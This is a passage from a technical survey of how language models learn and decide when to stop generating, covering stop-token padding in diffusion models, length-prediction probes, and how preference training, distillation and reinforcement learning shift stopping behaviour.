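The errors look small only because the texts are short. If all lengths from 1 to 1,000 are equally likely, the true mean is about 500. Reading the probabilities as hazards gives 632 with a single stop token and a canvas of 1,000 positions, but only 39 if stop tokens fill the rest of the canvas. The survival product is wrong for a padded model because it treats endings at different positions as independent, but with this padding a stop token at position 2 guarantees another at position 3. The correct mean for a padded model is 1 plus the sum of 1 − p(k) over all positions, where p(k) is the probability of a stop token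 at position k.

With a single stop token, the estimate also depends on canvas size. The probabilities add up to 1, so if they are spread thinly, the product levels off at about 37% instead of falling to zero, and every unused position adds about 0.37 tokens to the estimate. For lengths spread evenly from 51 to 150, the method would predict 433 tokens on a canvas of 1,024 positions and 246 on one of 512.

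The main results come from base models, before instruction tuning. Nie and colleagues state that LLaDA's pretraining didn't pad texts with stop tokens, so the cumulative reading doesn't apply to that model. If each training sequence contains one ending, the error should make the canvas too long, which wastes time but doesn't hurt accuracy. If several texts share a sequence, p(k) also includes the endings of later texts.

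During instruction tuning, however, Nie and colleagues padded each response with stop tokens to the length of the longest in its batch, and trained the model to predict the padding too. To test what a model learns from this, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *VoidPadding*, trained LLaDA's base model on padded responses. They then blanked out each response completely and recorded the stop-token probabilities from a single pass, as Kobyzev and colleagues do. The average probability at each position closely matched the share of responses that had ended by then, so the key step in Kobyzev and colleagues' method is wrong for a model trained with padding.

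It is less clear why accuracy held up on the instruction-tuned models, where the error should make canvases too short. Perhaps the prompt often determines the length closely, so the cumulative curve jumps from near 0 to near 1 within a few positions and both readings give similar answers. This requires the uncertainty to be small. If lengths are spread evenly from 251 to 350, the method predicts 262 instead of about 300. Kobyzev and colleagues report decoding times for these models but not predicted lengths, so the size of the error is unknown.

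LLaDA's successor avoids the problem. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained it on responses with one stop token each and no padding. The model fills one block of blanks at a time, and the decoder adds another block only if the last one contains no stop token. The chance of stopping in a block is therefore conditional on not having stopped earlier, which makes it a hazard with time measured in blocks.

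### When a longer canvas gives a shorter answer

Padding with stop tokens also causes premature stops. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Padding*, asked LLaDA for a recursive factorial function in Python. It wrote the function when given 128 positions to fill, but when given 1,024 it wrote "Sure," and filled the rest with stop tokens.

This happens because the usual decoder keeps the predictions with the highest probability, wherever they are on the canvas. Few training responses were long enough to reach the last positions, so the model gives stop tokens a probability close to one there, and the decoder keeps them before it has filled in most of the answer.

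The stop tokens then spread to the left. Once position j holds a stop token, the chance that an earlier position i also holds one rises from P(L ≤ i) to P(L ≤ i) / P(L ≤ j). If lengths from 1 to 400 are equally likely, the chance at position 200 is 50% on a blank canvas, but 99.5% once position 201 holds a stop token. The model's most confident prediction is therefore often at the position just before the existing stop tokens, so the decoder fixes that position next. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this under idealised assumptions that ignore the wording of the answer. In one example, the model solved the problem correctly when they prevented it from attending to stop tokens already on the canvas.

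Nie and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With a canvas of 512 positions, the instruction-tuned LLaDA solved 12.9% of GSM8K problems when the decoder could fix its most confident predictions anywhere, and 73.8% when the decoder worked through blocks of 32 from left to right. The base model, trained without padding, scored 64.7% and 64.4% respectively.

Kim and colleagues tested the cause more directly by fine-tuning LLaDA's base model twice on the same data, changing only the padding. They used stop tokens for one version and, for the other, one stop token followed by a repeating cycle of seven special padding tokens, so that no single token dominated the end of the canvas. Both versions generated answers on a canvas of 1,024 positions without blocks.

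| Benchmark | Stop-token padding: accuracy | Average length in tokens | Seven padding tokens: accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.9% | 1.4 | 34.3% | 285.7 |
| GSM8K | 40.2% | 10.6 | 79.6% | 115.7 |
| HumanEval | 20.7% | 13.7 | 40.2% | 129.3 |

*BackPlay* (2026) uses another remedy, keeping stop tokens as padding but training the model to predict only the first 16 of them. Liu and colleagues instead use a single padding token that the decoder cannot select. With one block of 512 positions, this kept LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K at around 78%, compared with 28.4% for the original model.

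Changing the decoder can also help, without retraining. Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026), in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, ran LLaDA on 440 GSM8K problems with an evaluation program that other researchers had released. Accuracy fell from 77.7% with blocks of 32 tokens to 13.2% with one block of 256. They then allowed a stop token only where all the text before it was already filled in, which raised accuracy to 64.5%. Filling every position from left to right gave 79.3% with the same number of passes. Early stop tokens therefore explain about 51 of the 66 points between 13.2% and 79.3%, and filling in ordinary words too early explains the rest.

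The share of lost accuracy that restricting stop tokens recovers varies a lot between setups. In Makarov and colleagues' own program, the same restriction recovered only 3 of 21 lost points with one prompt and 22 of 47 with another. On GSM8K, it recovered most of the loss for the Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion models and almost none for Fast-dLLM v2. Diagnosing premature stopping on a large canvas therefore requires checking where the model placed its stop tokens, because a fall in accuracy alone is not enough evidence.

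With a block size of 256, the smallest Nemotron model put a stop token one to four positions after the leftmost blank in 139 answers, and 1% of these answers were correct. When it could place stop tokens only at the leftmost blank, it solved 84% of the same problems.

### A limit on how fast self-training can shorten answers

Developers often train diffusion models on their own outputs, mostly so that they need fewer passes. This self-distillation can gradually change when a model stops. Han (2026), in *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models*, proves a limit on the speed of this change. Let P be the model's probability of producing no stop token before the end of a given block. If the decoder fills at most n positions per pass, one round of self-distillation cannot lower that probability below Pⁿ.

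The proof concerns a decoder that fills n positions at once. Let g be the joint probability that they all hold ordinary text. Each position alone then holds ordinary text with probability at least g. The decoder draws them independently, so the probability that none holds a stop token is at least gⁿ. The cumulative hazard is the negative log of the probability of no stop token, so one round can multiply it by at most n.

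The limit is loose. With four positions per pass, a 90% chance of getting past a block without stopping could fall to 66% after one round, 19% after two and 0.1% after three. It also requires several conditions:

- The new model learns the distribution of its training data perfectly, and the data include no human-written text.
- The decoder chooses which positions to fill without looking at the tokens it is about to keep.
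- The chance of a stop token depends on where earlier stop tokens are, but not on what the text says.

Real models don't meet all of these conditions. Han ran LLaDA and Dream for four rounds on GSM8K, with four randomly chosen positions per pass. The average position of the first stop token fell from 199.4 to 47.0 for LLaDA and from 169.6 to 52.9 for Dream. The models kept writing after that token, and by the end every answer had text beyond it.

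To separate the causes, Han also decoded the newly trained models one token at a time. In LLaDA's first round, the first stop token moved forward by 51.6 positions because the new model didn't reproduce its training data exactly, and by another 48.3 because the decoder filled several positions at once. The second shift alone was within the limit, but the total exceeded it. It is unknown why the model didn't reproduce its data exactly, but padding seems to contribute little, since training without it also moved the stops forward.

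The condition about the text fails too. When Han varied the number of positions per pass for the original LLaDA, 5 of 10 measurements broke the limit. The theorem also does not cover the usual decoder, which keeps the most confident predictions.

Filtering the training data for correct answers didn't help. It raised LLaDA's measured accuracy from 13.5% to 21.7%, but the first stop token still moved to position 48.0, and accuracy on the text before it fell to 1.6%. The grader read the whole canvas and usually found the correct number after that token. Anyone who trains on filtered outputs should therefore cut each answer at its first stop token before grading it.

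### Remaining length in left-to-right models

A left-to-right model's stopping probability describes only the next token. The expected number of tokens still to come depends on all the later hazards:

E[L − t | L > t] = (S(t) + S(t + 1) + S(t + 2) + …) / S(t).

In the middle of a sentence, the next-token hazard is near zero whether five tokens remain or five hundred. Merzouk and colleagues tried to predict the remaining length from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. They used linear probes, which multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. A probe this simple can't do much computation, so if it predicts the length well, the hidden states must already contain that information in an accessible form.

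The study tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on up to seven datasets. One probe predicted total response length from the model's internal state at the last prompt token. On natural-language datasets, its average error was 57% to 88% of the error from always guessing the median. For Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, the probe's average error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for guessing the median. No predictor could have achieved an average error much below 35 tokens, because ten answers to the same question differed by about that much. Simple features of the question, such as its length and vocabulary, produced about half of the improvement over guessing the median.

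Another probe used the hidden state at every token to estimate how many tokens were left. To test whether the model gains information about length while it writes, Merzouk and colleagues compared the probe with a countdown that starts from the prompt-based prediction and subtracts one per token. The probe's average error was more than one token lower than the countdown's in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama on GSM8K, the average error was 36.6 tokens for the probe and 44.0 for the countdown.

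The estimates also change at particular words. In 1,287 answers by Qwen3-4B to GSM8K questions, the word "Wait" appeared 55 times. The predicted remaining length rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at "Wait", compared with a fall of 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. Such jumps are compatible with good forecasting, because even a perfect estimate, which falls by one per token on average, can rise sharply when the text takes an unexpected turn.

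The meaning of the jump is still uncertain. The probe may have learned to add tokens after "Wait", regardless of what the model is about to do. All 55 cases came from the half of the answers where the probe was least accurate. In one example, the estimate jumped from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained. A stronger test would check whether larger jumps go with larger increases in the length of the finished answers.

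Merzouk and colleagues dropped every answer that reached the cap of 1,024 tokens. This removed less than 1% of Llama's answers on GSM8K but 31% to 37.5% on a dataset of long reasoning problems. As with logged lengths, dropping capped answers biases the estimates towards short ones. It also excluded runaway generations from the probes' data, although other researchers have trained probes to warn of loops.

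In *OUTLETS*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a draft model to predict the remaining length. Many servers run a draft model, which is a small model that guesses several tokens ahead so that the main model only has to check them. The trained draft model predicted length more accurately than a small network that read the main model's hidden states. A plausible reason is that a draft model's training already rewards it for looking further ahead. When servers used the predictions to run short requests first, the slowest 1% of waiting times for short requests fell by about a third.

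### The Length Value Model

The log-t curves fitted earlier describe a response's length before it starts. The Length Value Model of Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, updates its forecast at every token. It is a separate language model, trained on finished responses from the model whose lengths it predicts. Its target borrows from reinforcement learning, where a value is the expected sum of future rewards. Each token costs a small fixed amount, and costs further in the future count for less. If R tokens remain, the target is

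−(1 − γ^R),

where γ is a constant slightly below 1. The result is close to 0 near the end of a response and close to −1 when much remains, so a few very long responses can't dominate the training.

In survival terms, if an alarm goes off with probability 1 − γ at each token, then 1 − γ^R is the chance that it goes off before the response ends. The model predicts the average of this chance, and converting that average into a number of tokens underestimates the expected length whenever the length is uncertain. For example, if γ is 0.99 and the response is equally likely to have 10 or 1,000 tokens left, the expected number is 505, but converting the correct prediction back into tokens gives 79. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this bias. It may be acceptable for a scheduler that only has to rank requests, but it would make an estimate of total cost far too low.

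The forecasts are still useful. The 32-billion-parameter model predicted total length from the prompt with an average relative error of 9.8% on mathematics, 14.9% on code and 17.1% on general instructions. Its error was also lower than an earlier method's, at 26.9% versus 32.6% before generation and 15.1% versus 26.7% when both could update their forecasts during generation.

Zhang and colleagues also used it to control length. At each step, it estimates how much text would follow each candidate token, and the decoder favours those that lead to shorter or longer continuations. On GSM8K, answers shortened to around 200 tokens were still correct about 63% of the time, compared with 6% when a hard limit cut them off. On competition mathematics, the method was also more accurate at the same length than adjusting the stop token's probability. That makes sense, because raising the stop probability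 can end an answer partway through, while steering every token can produce a shorter but complete solution.

### Does the model use this information to stop?

A model could stop well without forecasting length, simply by recognising when an answer is complete. The remaining length would still be partly predictable from its hidden states, because they represent the difficulty of the question and the progress made so far, both of which are related to length. The Length Value Model and the draft model provide even less evidence about the main model's decisions, because they are separate predictors trained to estimate length.

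Merzouk and colleagues also changed the hidden states. At every token, they added the direction in which the probe's estimate increases to one layer of Llama 3.1. At layer 24, the average answer on GSM8K was 227 tokens long without any change, 155 with the strongest push towards short answers, and 283 with the strongest push towards long ones. Few answers reached the length cap.

This shows that the direction can influence length, but not that the model normally relies on it. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 and the range of strengths after seeing the results, and they did not compare the direction with a random one. At layer 8, a moderate push towards longer answers made them shorter, and at layer 16 it made most of them run to the cap. Pushing along this direction may also have made the model wordier, which would lengthen answers without affecting how it decides to stop.

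To test whether the model uses the length information in its hidden states to decide when to stop, one could remove that information during normal generation and measure the stopping probability at places where answers usually end. If the model relies on the information, the probability should change even though the text so far is identical. Comparing only the lengths of finished answers can't show whether the removal changed the stopping decision or what the model wrote before it.

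## Training experiments that shift when models stop

Researchers can test how a model decides to stop by changing its hidden states after training, or by changing the training itself and measuring how stopping responds. Ordinary next-token training gives a baseline because it rewards a model for matching how often the training texts end. Later training stages use other losses, so a shift in stopping may indicate what those stages reward.

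### Learning to stop from short texts

Next-token training can affect more than where an output ends. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of networks on the same data, one with a stop token at the end of each text and one without. One task was to translate artificial commands into actions, such as "turn left thrice" into three left turns. The networks saw only short action sequences in training and were then tested on longer ones. To separate what a network wrote from where it stopped, the researchers also forced outputs to the correct length. The table gives the share of long sequences that were entirely correct.

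| Network | Longest training output | Free to stop | Forced to the correct length | Trained without a stop token, forced to the correct length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 22 tokens | 16% | 18% | 61% |
| LSTM | 40 tokens | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Transformer | 22 tokens | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| Transformer | 40 tokens | 0% | 97% | 100% |

The transformer in the last row got almost every long sequence right when its output length was forced, but none when it could end the sequence itself. For the LSTM in the first row, forcing the length barely helped, while leaving the stop token out of training more than tripled accuracy. Learning to stop had therefore also changed the content of the LSTM's outputs. Newman and colleagues plotted its hidden states and found that they got stuck in one cluster once the stop token became the most likely. When they forced the network to continue from there, it tended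 to repeat its last action or produce unrelated ones. In German-to-English translation, training without a stop token gave no consistent benefit, perhaps because real sentences contain other clues to their length.

In *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021) studied translation models that assign too much probability to short outputs. At each position in a reference translation, they compared the probability of stopping there with the probability of the whole remaining text. Stopping was more probable at 34% to 56% of positions, depending on the system.

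Their explanation is that the stop token needs a much wider range of probabilities than other tokens. If 20 tokens remain and each has a probability of 0.67, the remaining text has a probability of about 0.0003, so even a stopping probability of 0.001 makes stopping more probable than that text. Standard training treats the stop token like any other and doesn't push its probability that low. Kulikov and colleagues added a loss that penalises positions where stopping is more probable than the remaining text. At its strongest setting, the loss reduced the share of such positions from 34% to 3% in the best system and from 56% to 17% in the worst. Translations improved when the search kept many candidates, but not when it kept few. As with the empty translations, the problem mainly affects searches for the most probable output.

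A model can also match its training texts well and still stop too early for users who want longer ones. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, worked with three models whose developers had fine-tuned them on short image captions. The models' own captions averaged about ten words. Wu and colleagues had given the stop token extra weight in chest X-ray reports, but in this study the training step lowered the log probability of the stop token that ended each caption the model wrote. The loss did not specify what the model should write instead.

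For comparison, the researchers also blocked the stop token in the original models during generation. The table gives results for 1,000 images with detailed reference captions. GPT-4 rated coherence from 1 to 5.

| Model | Words: original | Stop token blocked | Retrained | Coherence: original | Stop token blocked | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 OPT | 9.6 | 35.8 | 28.7 | 3.12 | 2.05 | 2.87 |
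| BLIP-2 T5 | 9.6 | 30.4 | 34.1 | 3.13 | 1.33 | 3.27 |
| PaliGemma | 10.1 | 32.8 | 21.1 | 3.59 | 1.89 | 3.25 |

Blocking the stop token produced several short captions strung together, whereas the retrained models worked new details into the caption, such as a lit house behind two hugging children. A score for matching the objects, attributes and relations in the reference captions rose from 37–40 to 46–48. The retrained models also made more things up. For BLIP-2 T5, a measure of objects missing from the reference captions rose from 2.4 to 7.3, though some of those objects may have been in the picture but left out of the references, which were short for that test.

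Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva attribute the short captions to a bias towards the stop token, which appears in every training caption. But the token marks a real ending each time, so a model trained on ten-word captions should write ten-word captions. The experiment shows that the models could describe more than they normally did, not that their stopping probabilities were wrong for the captions they had learned from. The final length isn't evidence of a natural stopping point either, because the loss always lowers the stop token's probability and the researchers ended training when captions reached 60 tokens, the most that fitted on their graphics card.

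During this training, the stopping probability for BLIP-2 T5 dropped, rose substantially, then dropped again, and captions became much longer around the time of the second drop. The researchers suggest that the penalty affects whole sequences that tend to end early, as well as the final token. Length can therefore change because the model writes something different, even if it is as likely as before to stop after a complete caption.

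### Preference training compares whole answers

In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. A common method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ(β × [log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))]).

Here π(c) and π(r) are the model's probabilities for the whole chosen and rejected answers, and π₀ denotes the same probabilities before preference training. The constant β sets how strongly the difference counts, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

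DPO trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, that both end with a stop token. For each answer, it takes the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, and the loss depends only on the difference between the logs of the two ratios. Suppose training lowers the stopping probability at the end of both answers from 0.9 to 0.09. Both ratios shrink by a factor of ten, so the difference between their logs stays the same, and so does the loss. Next-token training would have penalised this drop heavily on every text. DPO has no term that keeps the stopping probability from changing, so updates to other tokens can shift it.

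Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured such a drift in *TD-DPO*. They trained models to talk with autistic children in therapy exercises and wanted to prevent sycophancy, such as praising a wrong answer. They fine-tuned the models on clinical dialogues and then trained them on 912 pairs of short replies. In each pair, GPT-4.1 had turned one reply into the other with as few edits as possible.

They gave the model an expert-checked reference reply and recorded the stopping probability at its end. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B, this probability was substantially lower after DPO than after fine-tuning alone. Both models received the same text, so differences in their own writing can't explain the drop. They then let each model continue for 16 more tokens, always taking the most likely one. The stopping probability stayed lower after DPO, and in more cases than with fine-tuning alone, it never rose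 above 0.3.

The table shows how the replies changed. The repetition rate is based on repeated sequences of four. The last three rows use DPO variants that double the weight of tokens that differ between the two replies and halve the weight of tokens they share.

| Training | Average tokens per reply | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 9.5 | 0.98% |
| DPO | 17.8 | 4.13% |
| DPO, reweighted in the rejected reply only (TD-DPO) | 7.8 | 0.33% |
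| DPO, reweighted in both replies | 11.0 | 1.41% |
| DPO, reweighted in the chosen reply only | 17.2 | 5.28% |

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, DPO raised the share of replies without sycophancy from 58% to 87%, and TD-DPO raised it to 92%. Reducing sycophancy did not require longer replies.

Lai and colleagues argue that DPO needlessly changes the tokens that both replies share. These presumably include the stop token, and the last three rows fit this account. Reweighting only the rejected reply halves the push against its stop token but leaves the push for the chosen reply's stop token at full strength, and it produced the shortest replies. Reweighting only the chosen reply does the opposite, and it produced the longest replies of the three. But ordinary DPO weights both stop tokens equally and still produced replies of 17.8 tokens, so the balance between the two pushes can't be the whole explanation.

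The training data could also explain why replies grew longer under DPO. Chosen replies averaged 16.3 characters and rejected ones 12.8, so DPO could have trained the model to favor longer replies. TD-DPO kept replies short with the same pairs, which counts against this explanation, but its weights also change how much the length difference matters. A better test would be to train on pairs in which the chosen reply is shorter. If replies still grew, the length difference in the original data couldn't be the reason.

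### When student and teacher use different stop tokens

Distillation trains a smaller student model to imitate a larger teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own responses and the teacher scores every token. As *When EOS Tokens Disagree* explains, the score for a token is

A = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

A positive score raises the student's probability of producing the token, and a negative score lowers it. The problem arises when the two models prefer different stop tokens, as the Qwen3 base student and its teacher do.

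Suppose the student has just finished a correct answer and gives its end-of-text token a probability of 0.8. The teacher gives that token only 0.001, but gives 0.95 to its own stop token, end-of-turn. If the student samples end-of-text, the score is log(0.001/0.8), or about −6.7, so training severely penalizes the student for stopping where the teacher would also have stopped.

The student can't easily learn to use the teacher's token instead, because the teacher scores only tokens the student has drawn. The experiments used 200 training steps with 64 responses each, or 12,800 responses in total. At the student's initial probability of about 10⁻¹¹, the chance of drawing the teacher's token at the end of at least one response would be about one in eight million.

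*When EOS Tokens Disagree* found that this training on mathematics problems lowered the student's probability for its own stop token from roughly 0.8 to near zero. In severe cases, a large share of responses ran to the limit of 7,168 tokens. Many contained the correct answer early and then became repetitive. Longer responses therefore did not indicate more reasoning, and accuracy sometimes improved despite the extra length.

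Having the software accept both tokens as endings hardly changed response length, because the student almost never draws the second token and the loss still penalizes the first. Treating all stop tokens as a single action did work. This repair adds up their probabilities in each model before computing the score, which in the example becomes log(0.951/0.8), or about +0.17, so the student now gets a small push towards stopping. Two other repairs worked about as well. One moved the teacher's total stopping probability onto the student's token, and the other did the same and also removed every other stop token from the student's choices.

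Merging the stop tokens also shortened responses in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, although Llama's remained much longer than the teacher's. An audit of the configuration files would have missed the mismatch in Gemma, because the student's and teacher's settings list the same stop tokens but the two models had learned to prefer different ones.

This is good evidence about cause, because the researchers changed only how the loss handles stop tokens and the stopping probability recovered. The K2-Horizon model, whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training, also provided a natural control. Students from the later stages already gave the teacher's stop token substantial probability. Ordinary distillation didn't cause a collapse in these students, and the repair made little difference.

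Under ordinary distillation, the student from the earliest K2-Horizon stage learned the teacher's stop token, but later in training its stopping probability fell towards zero and almost all responses reached the limit. The same happened more gradually with merged stop tokens. The cause is unknown.

A smaller effect may explain why responses grew temporarily early in training even after the repair. Each further token exposes the student to more disagreement with the teacher, while stopping ends the comparison. A loss that counted disagreement over the whole response would take this into account, but on-policy distillation scores each token separately. The paper proves that the separate scores omit an upward push on the stop token's score equal to

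q × C,

where q is the student's stopping probability and C is the expected disagreement in the rest of the response. The omitted push is never negative, and it shrinks to zero as the student comes to agree with the teacher. It could therefore contribute to early growth in length, but the researchers don't claim that it must.

### Reinforcement learning and long wrong answers

When developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, responses often become longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of this growth comes from an error in the loss. Many researchers had taken the growth as a sign that the models were learning to reflect and check their work.

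The usual method, GRPO, draws several responses to each question and gives each one a reward, typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. A response's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half the responses are correct, the correct ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1. GRPO then divides each response's score evenly among its tokens.

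A penalty of −1 therefore becomes −0.01 per token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only −0.001 per token in one of 1,000. For correct answers, the same division favours short ones, which gain 0.01 per token instead of 0.001. The net effect on length depends on how often the model is wrong, and the push towards longer responses should be strongest on questions it usually fails.

This also affects the stopping probability directly, because each finished response has one stop token, which receives the same score as every other token in that response. GRPO therefore pushes down the stopping probability ten times as hard at the end of the 100-token wrong answer as at the end of the 1,000-token one, even though both answers are equally wrong.

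Liu and colleagues derived the gradient of the expected reward and found that it includes neither the division by length nor the one by the standard deviation. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO, removes both. It can divide by a constant instead, such as the token budget, so a token in a wrong answer receives the same penalty however long the answer is.

They compared the methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. Under both, responses grew at first as the reward rose, so some of the growth doesn't depend on the error. With GRPO, responses kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO prevented most of this later growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter. The comparison changed two things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from dividing by length. They also examined five open-source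 implementations of PPO, an older method, and found that all five divided by response length, although the PPO formula doesn't. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven other methods that leave the division out.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that wrong answers mattered, in a different kind of experiment. It compared two versions of a fine-tuning method similar to GRPO, and the version that learned from both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than the one that learned only from correct responses. In *R²PO* (2026), correct answers on 100 grade-school maths problems averaged 212 tokens both early and late in GRPO training, while the average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens. The length error predicts this pattern, but the increase is only 5%, and the number of wrong answers among 100 such problems may be small.

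*Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, reports nearly the opposite problem. Its loss counted every token equally, which the researchers argue gives more credit to longer responses. Responses kept growing even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt, a pattern the researchers call "length inertia". Doubling the maximum length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but added little reward.

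Those measurements are more convincing than the explanation. A long response does carry more total weight when every token counts equally, but it also does in the gradient that Liu and colleagues derived, which favours longer responses only if they earn more reward. Responses grow even on questions that the model already gets right, so something other than accuracy is lengthening them, but this doesn't establish that the cause is how the loss counts tokens.

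The reward may not encourage the model to stop. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a response earned the full reward if it contained the correct final answer, so useless text after that answer didn't lower the reward. *Ring-Zero* had a related problem with one answer format. Responses quickly grew longer, but the reward didn't improve. The researchers switched to a stricter format to keep useless text at the end from lengthening responses.

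The length cap also affects the training signal. A response that reaches the cap before giving an answer receives no reward, so training treats a censored response as a wrong one. This discourages responses that approach the cap, which may be why *Ring-Zero*'s responses expanded when the cap rose. It also penalizes sound reasoning that needed more tokens. DAPO, a variant of GRPO from 2025, offers two ways to handle capped responses. Developers can leave them out of the loss, which avoids penalizing unfinished reasoning but also leaves runaway generations unpenalized. Or they can subtract a penalty that grows over the last stretch before the cap, which builds a preference for shorter responses into the reward.

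### One shift in stopping, several possible causes

If a model's probability for its usual stop token at the end of complete answers fell from 0.8 to 0.1 during training, the cause could be mismatched stop tokens, as in the distillation experiments. It could also be a flaw in the loss, such as GRPO's division by length, or training data and rewards that really favour longer answers. Each of these would produce the same fall in the hazard and longer responses, so researchers have to change one part of the training and repeat the training to find the cause.

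| Suspected cause | Change to make | Expected result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched stop tokens | Treat all stop tokens as one action in the loss | Stopping recovers with the same data and teacher |
| Flaw in the loss | Correct only the flawed term | The excess length disappears with the same data and rewards |
| Preference for length in the data or rewards | Remove the link between length and preference or reward | Responses shorten with the same loss |

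The distillation experiments with Qwen3 meet this standard because they changed only the treatment of stop tokens. Dr. GRPO falls short because it corrected two terms at once. Lai and colleagues varied the weights in the loss, but the chosen replies in their training pairs were still longer than the rejected ones. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva showed that pushing the stop token down lengthens captions, but this is weak evidence about why the captions were short.

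A successful repair also doesn't rule out other causes. Merging the stop tokens fixed the Qwen3 student but not the late collapse in K2-Horizon. A model trained on preference pairs and then with reinforcement learning could have developed a different fault at each stage.

Someone who has only the finished model can add up the probabilities of all its stop tokens to check whether stopping probability has merely moved from one token to another. If the total is also low, a mismatch between the teacher's and student's stop tokens during training could still be the cause, since the Qwen3 student lost its own stop token without learning the teacher's. Telling this cause apart from a flawed loss or a reward for length requires access to the training process.

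## Forcing a model to continue or to stop early

Researchers don't need access to the training process to experiment on how a trained model stops. A response doesn't show what the model would have written next, so to learn whether it stopped too early, they have to make it continue and see whether the result improves. To learn whether it stopped too late, they have to cut the response short and see whether the result is just as good.

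Studies differ in how they judge whether an answer forced early is as good as one given after full reasoning. *ESTAR* (2026) defines a safe stopping point as one where the two answers match. That definition suits someone who only wants to save tokens, but a stop counts as safe even if the matching answers are wrong. Most other studies compare the forced answer with the correct one.

### Side effects of the intervention

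Both tests put the model in a context it rarely encounters. If the software blocks a stop token, the model has to continue from a point where its training texts usually ended. If the software adds the word "Wait", the text contains an expression of doubt that the model didn't generate. A poor continuation may therefore result from the intervention, so it doesn't prove that the stop was well timed.

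*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) measured this side effect while studying a 9-billion-parameter model that had trained repeatedly on the same solutions and then lost accuracy when trained further on other data. The researchers added "Wait" to every response that ended before 1,024 tokens or without a marked final answer. This should have restored the model's accuracy if its only problem was stopping too soon. It removed 41% of the extra loss after further training on instructions, but only 6.5% after training on bare answers. In undamaged models, the same cue lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points in most cases and by 9.3 in one. Continuing only the responses without a marked answer worked better after training on bare answers, giving the damaged model an accuracy of 37.6% instead of 26.1%.

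*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) checked for such side effects by comparing forced long reasoning with 312 naturally long responses from a 32-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell with length in both groups, and at 12,000 to 16,000 tokens it was 47.3% for natural responses and 48.2% for forced ones. The paper concludes that the decline isn't an artefact of forcing. But harder problems tend to draw longer responses, so accuracy would fall with natural length even if the extra tokens did no harm. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes a better design, which randomly assigns token budgets to repeated runs of the same problem.

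An improvement after forced continuation is also ambiguous, because the model has had a second try at the problem. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared one extended attempt with the majority answer from several independent attempts, using a total of 16,000 tokens for each approach. The majority answer was up to 22% more accurate. An auditor should therefore check whether continuing a response helps more than starting again with the same number of tokens.

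### Shifting the odds of stopping

A gentler intervention adds a constant b to the stop token's logit, the score that softmax turns into a probability. Let z be that logit and R the sum of the exponentials of all other logits. Then the odds of stopping are

q/(1 − q) = e^z / R,

so adding b to z multiplies them by e^b. With a bias of 2, the odds rise about 7.4 times, and a stopping probability of 0.3 becomes 0.76. This is the same shift that extra weight on the stop token produces in training, where a weight of 5 corresponds to a bias of log 5, or about 1.6.

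Under plain sampling, a positive bias also raises the small probability of stopping where the text shouldn't end. In the earlier example, a stray stopping probability of 0.0005 at every token cut off 39% of 1,000-token texts. A bias of 2 raises that share to 97.5%. Greedy decoding avoids this problem because it always picks the most likely token.

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) shows how to get the results for every bias from a single greedy decoding run. The method is to record a margin at each step, the log probability of the most likely ordinary token minus that of the stop token. With bias b, the model stops at the first step where the margin is b or less. Suppose the margins at four successive sentence ends are 6, 3.2, 0.9 and −0.5, and are larger everywhere else. The unbiased model stops after the fourth sentence, a bias of 1 stops it after the third, and a bias of 3.5 stops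 it after the second.

The calculation is exact because the bias changes only the stop token's score. Until that token has the highest score, greedy decoding picks the same words as before, so the text and all later probabilities stay the same. For the same reason, a run with a bias of −10 contains the output for every bias above −10.

A modified version of the shortcut works for plain sampling. The bias leaves the relative odds of ordinary tokens unchanged, so one can sample a long text with the stop token blocked, record the stopping probabilities and calculate the survival function for any bias b. This fails under top-p sampling because the bias can change which tokens remain available.

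### A loss of content that looked like early stopping

Lee used the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images, and on four versions that other researchers had trained on preferences to mention fewer objects that aren't in the image. These versions do make fewer false mentions, but they also leave out more of the objects that are there. Preference training can change when a model stops, so they might be leaving objects out because they stop too soon.

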